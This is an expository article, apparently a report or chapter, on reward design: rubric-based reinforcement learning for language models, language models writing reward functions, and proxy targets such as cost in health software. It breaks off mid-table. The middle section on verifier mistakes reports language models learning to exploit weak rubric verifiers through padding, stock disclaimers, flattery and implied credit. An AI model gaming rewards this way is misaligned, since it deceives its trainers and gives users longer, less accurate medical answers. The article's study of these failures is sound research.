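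To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game in which every reward was an amount of money. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had understood the game. The average error, on the same scale as the nurse's 0.31 and 1.31, was 0.62 for the model based on sums and 0.57 for the one based on regret. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.69. The regret model was therefore more accurate, but neither model predicted individual choices very well.

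Learning with the wrong model mostly required more comparisons. With few comparisons, the regret model produced nearly perfect behaviour more often, but with many, both models produced it. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is less plausible when the task is outside their expertise. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the model based on sums is still the most common and remains appealing because it is simpler to use.

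The choice between the two models matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues show that the models agree when both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of a task that involves no chance. Two complete answers to the same question usually meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

### Why developers turned to rubrics

Developers have widely used comparisons to train language models, with people choosing between two answers instead of two clips. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the resulting reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

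In an experiment at Amazon, described in *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against an existing reward model. The language model's answers soon grew too long for the benchmarks' limits, and its score on a set of hard questions fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a penalty for length, the score was 71.4.

Exact checks don't require guessing what raters like, but a patient's question has many good answers that differ in wording, order and detail. An answer also has to be accurate, complete, safe and clear, and a single pass or fail can't show that it meets some of these criteria but not others.

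Rubrics break the judgement into smaller ones. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to grade essays. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers first used them to evaluate language models and later to train them. In the simplest kind, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. A *verifier*, usually another language model, answers each one, and a formula combines the results:

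reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Gunjal and colleagues note that an exact check is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose someone asks whether their father, who took paracetamol an hour ago and is still in pain, can take another dose. The model replies that he should wait until at least four hours after the last dose, check what else he is taking, and ask a pharmacist if it still hurts. An invented rubric might score the reply like this:

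| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against another dose now | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the minimum gap of four hours | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol | 4 | No | 0 |
| Suggests a pharmacist or doctor if the pain continues | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Contains no false medical statements | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | | **16** |

The reward is 16/20, or 0.80. A lenient verifier might accept "check what else he is taking" as the warning about cold remedies and give the reply 1.00. Suppose the model instead writes two pages about pain relief that include the warning but also claim, wrongly, that coffee stops paracetamol from working. A perfectly accurate verifier would give this answer 17/20, or 0.85, because the warning earns more than the false statement loses and the rubric has no criterion for length.

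The wording of a criterion determines how much the verifier has to know. Zhang and colleagues contrast two criteria for an answer about why water expands when it freezes. A verifier only has to read the answer to check whether it attributes the expansion to hydrogen bonding, but has to know the science to judge whether the explanation is scientifically accurate.

### Gains from training on rubrics

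Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. A small model trained on them scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, than one trained on a judge's overall scores from 1 to 10, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test.

A further experiment, which trained on questions from HealthBench itself and tested on others, shows where the gain comes from:

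| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score from a judge | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer instead of a rubric produces most of the same improvement over the plain judge, so much of the value comes from the expert knowledge rather than the list format. Gunjal and colleagues also got better results when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score than when they used the weighted formula, although a single score makes it harder to see why an answer did badly. HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics written by doctors, so training on rubrics prepares a model for that kind of test. The improvement on the multiple-choice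 test is smaller, but that test is less like the training.

Zhang and colleagues found that training on rubrics generally helped more when they also rewrote the questions. For a request as broad as explaining machine learning, nobody can list everything a good answer might contain, so the criteria become vague. They therefore turned broad requests into specific scenarios with a narrower range of good answers. Training with the rewritten questions raised the model's score on the hard questions from 71.0 to 76.5, while using rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. On three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which were unlike the training questions, the average rose by 6.3 points with the rewritten questions and by 1.7 with the originals. However, part of the method is to replace questions that are hard to score with ones that are easier to score.

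A rubric can use exact checks for some criteria and a language model's judgement for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, applied this approach to questions about images. For a criterion such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the time from the answer without seeing the correct time, and ordinary code compares the two. Training with these rewards raised the model's average score across 15 benchmarks by 4.7 points. Exact checks of the final answer alone produced most of that gain, and the rubrics added 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

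Rubrics can also help by giving partial credit. In a common training method, the model attempts each question several times and learns only from differences between the rewards. If the reward is pass or fail and the model succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that eight attempts at a question will all fail and the model will learn nothing from it.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite people's questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and combined these with an automatic measure of the search results. The share of questions for which the model's attempts received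 different rewards rose from 6.5% to 44%, and search results improved by up to 6.7%. The experiment used a public set of general questions, so it doesn't show that the method works for financial advice.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

All of these gains depend on a verifier that can misjudge an answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's progress comes from such mistakes. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with rubrics. For each field, they ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

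Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges and did not affect the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the verifier had just started to credit and calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three judges rejected. For example, if the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 39 of them, the share is 39%. Requiring all three to agree makes this a cautious estimate.

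| Verifier in training | Field | Agreement with reference judges before training | New credits that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15 to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19 to 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria, which seemed tolerable. But training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so the model learned to write answers that the verifier misjudged. By the end, nearly two thirds of the model's apparent new successes in medicine were false. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise, which suggests that the problem is not limited to small models.

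HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.6%. The scores given by the weak verifier kept rising, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 of these false credits. In 36%, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, such as one that named one symptom when the criterion required two. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied, as with the advice to check what else the father is taking. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic instead of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred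 in nearly the same proportions for both.

Models can also get higher scores from a verifier through style. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical problems, and studies them by building known biases into a verifier.

Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model itself. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores. They also found that the untrained medical model earned 75% of the reference judges' points with the rubric in view and 25% without it. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the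 rubric above 38%. The model could apparently produce most of what the rubrics asked for, but could not reliably identify what to include without them.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A verifier that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a bad answer if the criteria are incomplete. To separate this problem from the verifier's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three reference judges compare the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

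The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as an error. A longer answer has more chances to meet the "include" criteria, and the errors it adds lower its score only slightly. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell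 from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can meet such criteria by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor, without reasoning about safety.

The 78.4% partly reflects the instructions given to judges who had no rubric. They were told to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors, which nearly describes how the trained model writes. Different instructions might have produced a smaller majority. The size of the majority also depended on the questions. On HealthBench, judges without a rubric preferred the original model in only 57% of the cases with a clear result, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the other medical questions. The original model's answers were about as long on both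 sets of questions, but training lengthened them less on HealthBench.

All the judges were language models, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another when applying a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. They did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would prevent the decline, so their experiments do not confirm the explanation, though it fits the data well.

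### What a better verifier can fix

A better verifier mostly fixes credit given in error. In the paracetamol example, it would lower the short reply's reward from 1.00 to 0.80 because the reply never mentions cold remedies. It would still give 0.85 to the two pages with the false claim about coffee, because that is the correct score under the rubric. To change that score, somebody has to revise the criteria or their weights.

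Both problems lowered the quality of the models' answers. In medicine, overall ratings made without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. Ratings therefore fell less than half as much with the strong verifier. Omissions in the rubrics and the strong verifier's own mistakes probably account for much of the remaining decline.

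A strong verifier is expensive, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make a weak one harder to exploit. Their method ignores a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. They compared the weak verifier's scores with those of a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. Without the method, the stronger judge's score for science answers peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising. With half of the criteria ignored, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points from a slightly higher peak.

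The method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Averaged over the last third of training, the science score was 57.4% with the method and 50.4% without it, both well below the peak. An engineer would do better to stop training at the peak, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Ignoring criteria at random also can't make up for a criterion that nobody wrote.

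One remedy for omissions is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid. Gunjal and colleagues included such criteria in their rubrics, but removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that the language model wrote poor ones, because writing useful ones requires anticipating how another model will go wrong. A doctor can list the four or five facts that a good answer about paracetamol needs, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing that a bad answer might contain.

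## Having language models write the reward function

A language model can also write the reward function as code from a description of the task in ordinary language. If this worked reliably, a nurse could tell the delivery robot to bring medicine promptly and keep out of the patients' way, and nobody would have to choose a penalty. Language models do write rewards that train robots well, often better than rewards written by experts. But the best results come from testing many versions against a score that somebody has already supplied, and that score can leave out what the nurse cares about.

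### The reward-writing loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set out the loop that many later methods follow:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward, and writes several reward functions.
2. A program trains an agent on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function, the F of the reward design problem, scores the trained agents.
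4. The model receives the best reward function and a report on the training, and writes new versions.

Eureka had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times for each task, for up to 400 reward functions per task. GPT-4 receives a report listing the value of each part of the reward at several points in training. If one part hardly changes, the agent has not learned to increase it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace that part.

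*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this loop on a task where a simulated robot arm must press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions from the same description, and all eight passed the checks on their code. The researchers trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The loop kept the best reward function, which had separate parts for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. The model then revised this function after seeing how the value of each part had changed during training.

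Without the scores, an engineer would have had eight plausible programs and no easy way to tell which one worked. Reading the code may not help much either. Ma and colleagues give a reward function for turning an object in a robot's hand. Its "angular velocity penalty" starts at a speed of 0.5 and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5, although the name suggests that faster spinning is penalized more. If the agent scores well, nothing in the loop would prompt a correction.

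### Which parts of the loop help

Researchers have proposed many variations on Eureka, usually testing each on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing them under the same conditions. The paper compares six methods on 21 simulated tasks, with one language model, Claude Opus 5, writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth trained four.

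A method called REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods' results were hard to tell apart. Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights.

The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

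- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the model a summary of the results
- scoring candidates by whether the agent completed the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its own work

Giving the model the environment's code, tips on reward design and a separate report on each part of the reward had no clear benefit. This is surprising because removing the separate reports lowered the average score by 28.6% in Eureka's own tests. The tasks were different, and a 2026 model may need less help than GPT-4 did.

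Simple choices also worked well together. The researchers tried 24 combinations on four tasks and arrived at two new methods, which ranked first and second across all 21 tasks.

Training statistics can also fail to reveal a serious fault. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied a cooking game in which a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. The game's standard bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot goes only to the chef at the pot. When each chef learned from its own reward, the one passing ingredients earned nothing for it, and the two never learned to cooperate. Splitting the same bonus equally between them solved the problem without changing the team's total reward.

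Urgun and Gungor therefore gave a language model separate measurements of which actions a reward favoured or how it divided credit. On three cooperative tasks, the rewards the model repaired using these measurements led to better results than the rewards it produced without them. Somebody had to decide in advance what to measure for each task, so the improvement came partly from human knowledge of what could go wrong.

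### What the scores missed

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched 257 clips of trained agents to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated every clip for *completion* (whether the agent achieved the task) and most clips for *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way they expected). They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

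The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation with a robot arm | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistance to a patient | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Walking and crawling by a humanoid | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

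The low correlations have different causes. On the assistive tasks, the raters' judgments were more favorable than the benchmark scores because the arm reached the patient and looked right. The raters often could not see whether the tool was touching its target, so the benchmark may have measured completion more accurately. On the humanoid tasks, the raters' judgments were less favorable because the benchmark rewarded upright or low postures and forward movement, even when the result did not look like walking or crawling.

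Nine of the 67 humanoid agents earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote a program by hand that earned about as much by rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not just how the agents had learned.

In a simulated itch-scratching task, one agent scored well on the supplied reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. That would be enough to cause a real patient severe pain. The agent did badly on the benchmark's separate measure of patient preferences. The benchmark's designers had evidently thought about the patient's comfort, but a search that used only the main reward could still produce an agent that disregarded it.

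These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both authors. The 95% interval for the assistive tasks runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and the humanoid figure comes from just two tasks. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But 3 kilonewtons is clearly too much force for scratching an itch, even without more raters.

Some methods use a model that can interpret images to judge the agent, instead of a benchmark score. In the same study, such a judge was about as accurate as the human raters on weak agents. On the highest-scoring agents, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. The difference is tentative, but it suggests that the model's judgments become less accurate as the agent improves.

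*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a robot dog. When told to trot, the robot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, which still earns a high reward for moving forward. The paper's method gives the reward-writing model a second model's comments on videos and a searchable record of earlier attempts. On three unusual gaits, the agents' average accuracy was 51% with both the comments and the record, 11% with only the comments, and 2% with neither.

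People preferred the resulting movements to those from other methods in a modest 51 to 63% of comparisons. The automatic ratings could be badly wrong. A panel of models rated one agent's trot 3.94 out of 5, but the agent scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness.

A person can also give the comments. Ma and colleagues had someone watch a simulated humanoid learning to run and describe what needed to change. They showed 20 other people the resulting runner beside the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with the person's comments because its gait was steadier, even though it was slower.

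### Writing a reward without trying it out

The loop depends on training many agents, some of them on bad rewards. On the humanoid tasks in BIRD, one search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A hospital that wanted to automate insulin doses could not try 40 reward functions on its patients, and it might not have a simulator it trusted.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested how well a language model can write a reward from text alone. The three test problems were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars in highway traffic. Each problem had two alternative true rewards, which the model writing the reward could not see.

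A separate model wrote two descriptions of each true reward, one realistic and one detailed. The realistic description resembled what a careful person might write. The detailed one came from a model that had seen the reward's code, and it included how much one thing was worth relative to another.

In *direct writing*, the model turns the description straight into a reward function. The researchers' own method, EARS, has more steps. Two copies of a model, one playing the stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. A program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two of these features, and the model uses the description to pick the better outcome in each pair. The program then looks for feature weights that fit these choices.

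Suppose the features are a patient's total glucose risk and total insulin, with penalties of a and b per unit. If the model prefers a risk of 10 with 100 units of insulin to a risk of 20 with 50 units, the first option must have the smaller penalty, so 10a + 100b < 20a + 50b, and b is less than 0.2a. If the model also prefers a risk of 20 with 50 units to a risk of 18 with 100 units, b must be more than 0.04a. These two answers narrow b to between 0.04a and 0.2a without requiring the model to provide a weight.

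The researchers compared each reward with the true one using the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is 1 when two rewards rank trajectories identically. These are the averages for four of the six true rewards:

| Goal | Realistic description, direct | Realistic description, EARS | Detailed description, direct | Detailed description, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: protect health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
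| Insulin: reduce cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps and smoothness | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Plain-language descriptions worked very well when the goal was simply a high average speed. They also helped with the cost of insulin, where a model given no description scored −0.20. When the goal was to protect the patient's health, writing the reward directly worked poorly with either description and scored 0.16 with none. But the same descriptions produced a good reward when the model first answered questions about them. A description, combined with what the model already knows about diabetes, can therefore contain enough information even when the model fails to translate it into weights.

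The insulin formula shows why the translation is difficult. The true reward is highest at a blood glucose of about 139 mg/dL. A reading of 200 lowers the reward by about 7 points, a reading of 70 lowers it by 25, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 10. The realistic description conveys only that readings far from the target are much worse and that less insulin is better. The detailed description equates one unit of insulin with one unit of a "transformed" glucose risk, but does not give the transformation. A model that uses a different transformation and keeps the stated trade-off will weigh insulin against glucose risk incorrectly. If the model compares two outcomes instead, it can judge which patient is better off.

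The evidence for this explanation is limited. Each figure is an average of three runs, and direct writing varied so much between runs that its scores of 0.27 and 0.21 are effectively the same. EARS discusses the features before asking the questions, and the experiment does not show how much each step contributed. The researchers trained no agents on the finished rewards, and language models wrote all the descriptions.

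The fourth row of the table shows that asking questions is not always enough. In the true traffic reward, safe gaps between cars have a tenth of the weight of speed. In the realistic description, the goal is a "sweet spot" between speed, safety and comfort, and nobody could infer that weighting from it. But neither method did well even with the detailed description, which gives the weights.

One of the pandemic rewards has an even stranger trade-off. In a simulation that lasts 192 time steps, tightening the rules by one level when nobody is infected is penalized as much as spending 100 steps at the strictest level of lockdown. In the realistic description, the agent should be "very hesitant" to do this, which is how an official might put it. Even with the detailed description, EARS reached only 0.32, and direct writing did worse, at −0.14.

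If an organisation already has a reward that works, it can limit the harm a language model might do by having the model only adjust that reward. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) describes a health programme that decides which pregnant women to phone. A planner might ask it to favour older patients slightly. A model that rewrote the whole reward could lose what made the programme effective, so VORTEX keeps the existing reward and has the model add a bonus for certain groups. The model then compares the results of successive versions. In one example, the programme's main score fell from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage of the chosen group rose from 22% to 27.5%. The planner doesn't have to choose a weight, but the language model still has to turn "slightly" into a number.

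### Beating experts at a given score

There is strong evidence that model-written rewards can outperform those of experts. Eureka's rewards produced higher scores than those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Ma and colleagues put the scores on a common scale and found an average improvement of 52%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* makes the stronger claim that model-written rewards are typically far better than human ones.

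The comparison even favoured the experts in one respect, because the training settings had been tuned for their rewards. But Eureka could search through 400 reward functions for each task and pick the best one using the same F that was used to judge the comparison. Its first attempts were generally worse than the experts' rewards, and it overtook them only after several rounds. This fits the results of direct writing, where the model had one attempt and no score it could use to improve.

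A reward can also train an agent well without describing the goal well. In BIRD, the search raised the agents' scores but did not bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks, and a reward's closeness to those had almost no relation to its agent's score. Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts', and a few that did much better were negatively correlated. Singh and colleagues' experiments with hunger and thirst had a similar result.

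So a language model can be better than an expert at finding a reward that raises F, and still fail to express what a person wants. In the itch-scratching example, the search found a reward that raised F, but F gave too little weight to the patient's arm.

People may still be able to help with the reward as well as with F. When Ma and colleagues started the search from an expert's reward instead of from scratch, results improved on every task, even where the expert's reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. In the hospital, a nurse could point out that the robot should track its steps through the waiting room, and a search could then find the best penalty for them. That penalty would still depend on how much F subtracts for each crossing, which the search cannot determine.

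## Who gets to set goals when goals must be written as mathematics

A reward function requires trade-offs, and in most projects so far the person who writes the code has chosen them. If the need for mathematics limits who can set goals for machines, we should expect engineers to have to translate other people's aims, convenient measures to replace the intended ones, and effort to shift toward tasks that are easy to score.

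### Translating other people's aims

Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is deciding which basic health posts to upgrade so that they can offer services such as childbirth care. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* that earlier mathematical work on the problem mainly maximised the number of people who could reach a facility. The planners also care about terrain and local politics, which they discuss in words and which are hard to put into a formula. In practice, their judgement and negotiations still largely determine the sites. The engineers had put only the part of the aim they could count into the formula. The planners could make up for the rest because the formula only suggested sites, whereas a delivery robot acts on its formula directly.

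People may also dislike behaviour that an engineer's formula scores highly. In an experiment described in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips of an agent, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. For some pairs, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The group was small, but seeing the totals should have made them more likely to agree with the formula.

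Trial and error adds to the problem, because the person who decides that the agent's behaviour looks right is often the engineer.

### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

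The software was meant to identify patients with great health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost the following year. Cost was a prediction target, which a model learns to estimate, rather than a reward, which an agent acts to increase. The developers still had to choose a measurable quantity to represent need, as someone writing a reward function must do for a goal.

Sicker patients generally cost more, so cost seemed a reasonable choice. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, discrimination, and mistrust between patients and doctors as possible reasons. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had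 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%.

The software had almost no faults as a predictor of cost. It did not use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped, because the bias came from using cost as the target.

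Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The cost model's group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model's group, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still choose cost. According to *Research Insights*, a summary from the US health-policy foundation NIHCM, adding predicted illness to the software's target reduced the bias by 84%.

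Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

People can object to using cost as a measure of need without knowing any mathematics. But such software is usually proprietary, so the doctors and patients may never have known that it used cost this way, and secrecy may have kept them out of the decision more than the mathematics did.

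### Effort goes to what people can score

The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products of this kind, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. The comparison gave companies a reason to improve their predictions of cost, but not of illness.

Something similar seems to have happened in AI. Developers of language models have concentrated on mathematics and programming. Minecraft agents have beaten the game's final monster but still struggle to build a good village house.

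Researchers also choose what to measure partly by how easy it is to score. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, wanted to help people without technical training get the website they had in mind. Comparing a finished website with someone's wishes takes a lot of expert time, so they mostly scored the written requirements from which a website would be built. They also checked some finished websites and found improvement there too.

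The evidence for this third consequence is circumstantial. Companies would want good programming tools even if code were hard to check, and building a house in Minecraft takes many steps whether or not anyone can score the result. The actuaries' comparison is a clearer example, because it used cost even though illness was also measurable.

### Whether people without training can write rewards

The argument so far rests on the assumption that ordinary people cannot write reward functions. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with online participants, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. They watched short videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then tried to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour.

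Each participant did this in two ways. They wrote a goal by picking the facts that should be true at the end, such as where the suitcase is. They wrote a reward function by filling in a grid with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, a robot might earn 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. A program computed the best behaviour under each reward function and compared it with the video.

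| Version of the study | People | Correct rewards | Correct goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks each | 15 | 47% | 18% |
| Videos showed which facts changed | 5 | 67% | 73% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The low figure for goals in the main study came mostly from one misunderstanding. Participants often listed facts that were true only partway through the video, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it put down before the end. Such a list describes a final state that the robot cannot reach. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. The study therefore gives no good reason to think either format is easier to get right.

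Participants still much preferred goals. In the main study, they spent an average of 149 seconds on a reward function and 82 on a goal, and 87% found goals easier. They also rated the workload higher for rewards, at 12.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 9.4 for goals.

These results weaken the idea that only specialists can write rewards, but more than half of the reward functions in the main study were wrong. Four of the 21 correct ones also allowed other behaviour that scored just as well. The trained participants in the Hungry Thirsty study had the same success rate, 47%, on a different task.

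The tasks were also tiny, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. The agents could not get stuck in loops, so nobody could make the mistake, common in Hungry Thirsty, of rewarding an agent for drinking forever. The videos showed participants the behaviour to reproduce, so they never had to decide what they wanted the agent to do.

People were much better at reading reward functions than at writing them. Rani and colleagues gave 15 other participants a finished reward function or goal and asked which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly 91% of the time for rewards and 93% for goals. Someone who can't write a reward function may therefore still recognize what a small one would lead to, and object to it.

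A better interface can also help. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 people, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, used a step-by-step tool to set up tasks and train simulated computer users. They generally rated it easy, but their ratings did not measure whether the resulting objectives matched what they intended.

### Tools that take over the mathematics

Some researchers would rather have people answer questions and let a program write the formula. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step procedure for this and illustrates it with driving.

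The first step is to list what matters about an activity, such as a taxi ride, and keep asking why it matters. A passenger who wants to avoid traffic probably wants to save time, and one who wants to avoid tolls wants to save money. Each underlying aim then gets a measure, such as seconds for time and dollars for cost.

In the second step, a program removes measures that others already determine. For example, if the fare depends only on distance and duration, a reward function that includes both does not need the fare. People or software must first work out which measures affect which others. The program then finds the cheapest set that covers everything on the list.

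The third step sets the weights. The program invents pairs of rides and asks which the passenger would rather take. Suppose a minute is worth somewhere between $0 and $4 to her:

| Slower ride | Faster ride | Price of each minute saved | Choice | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
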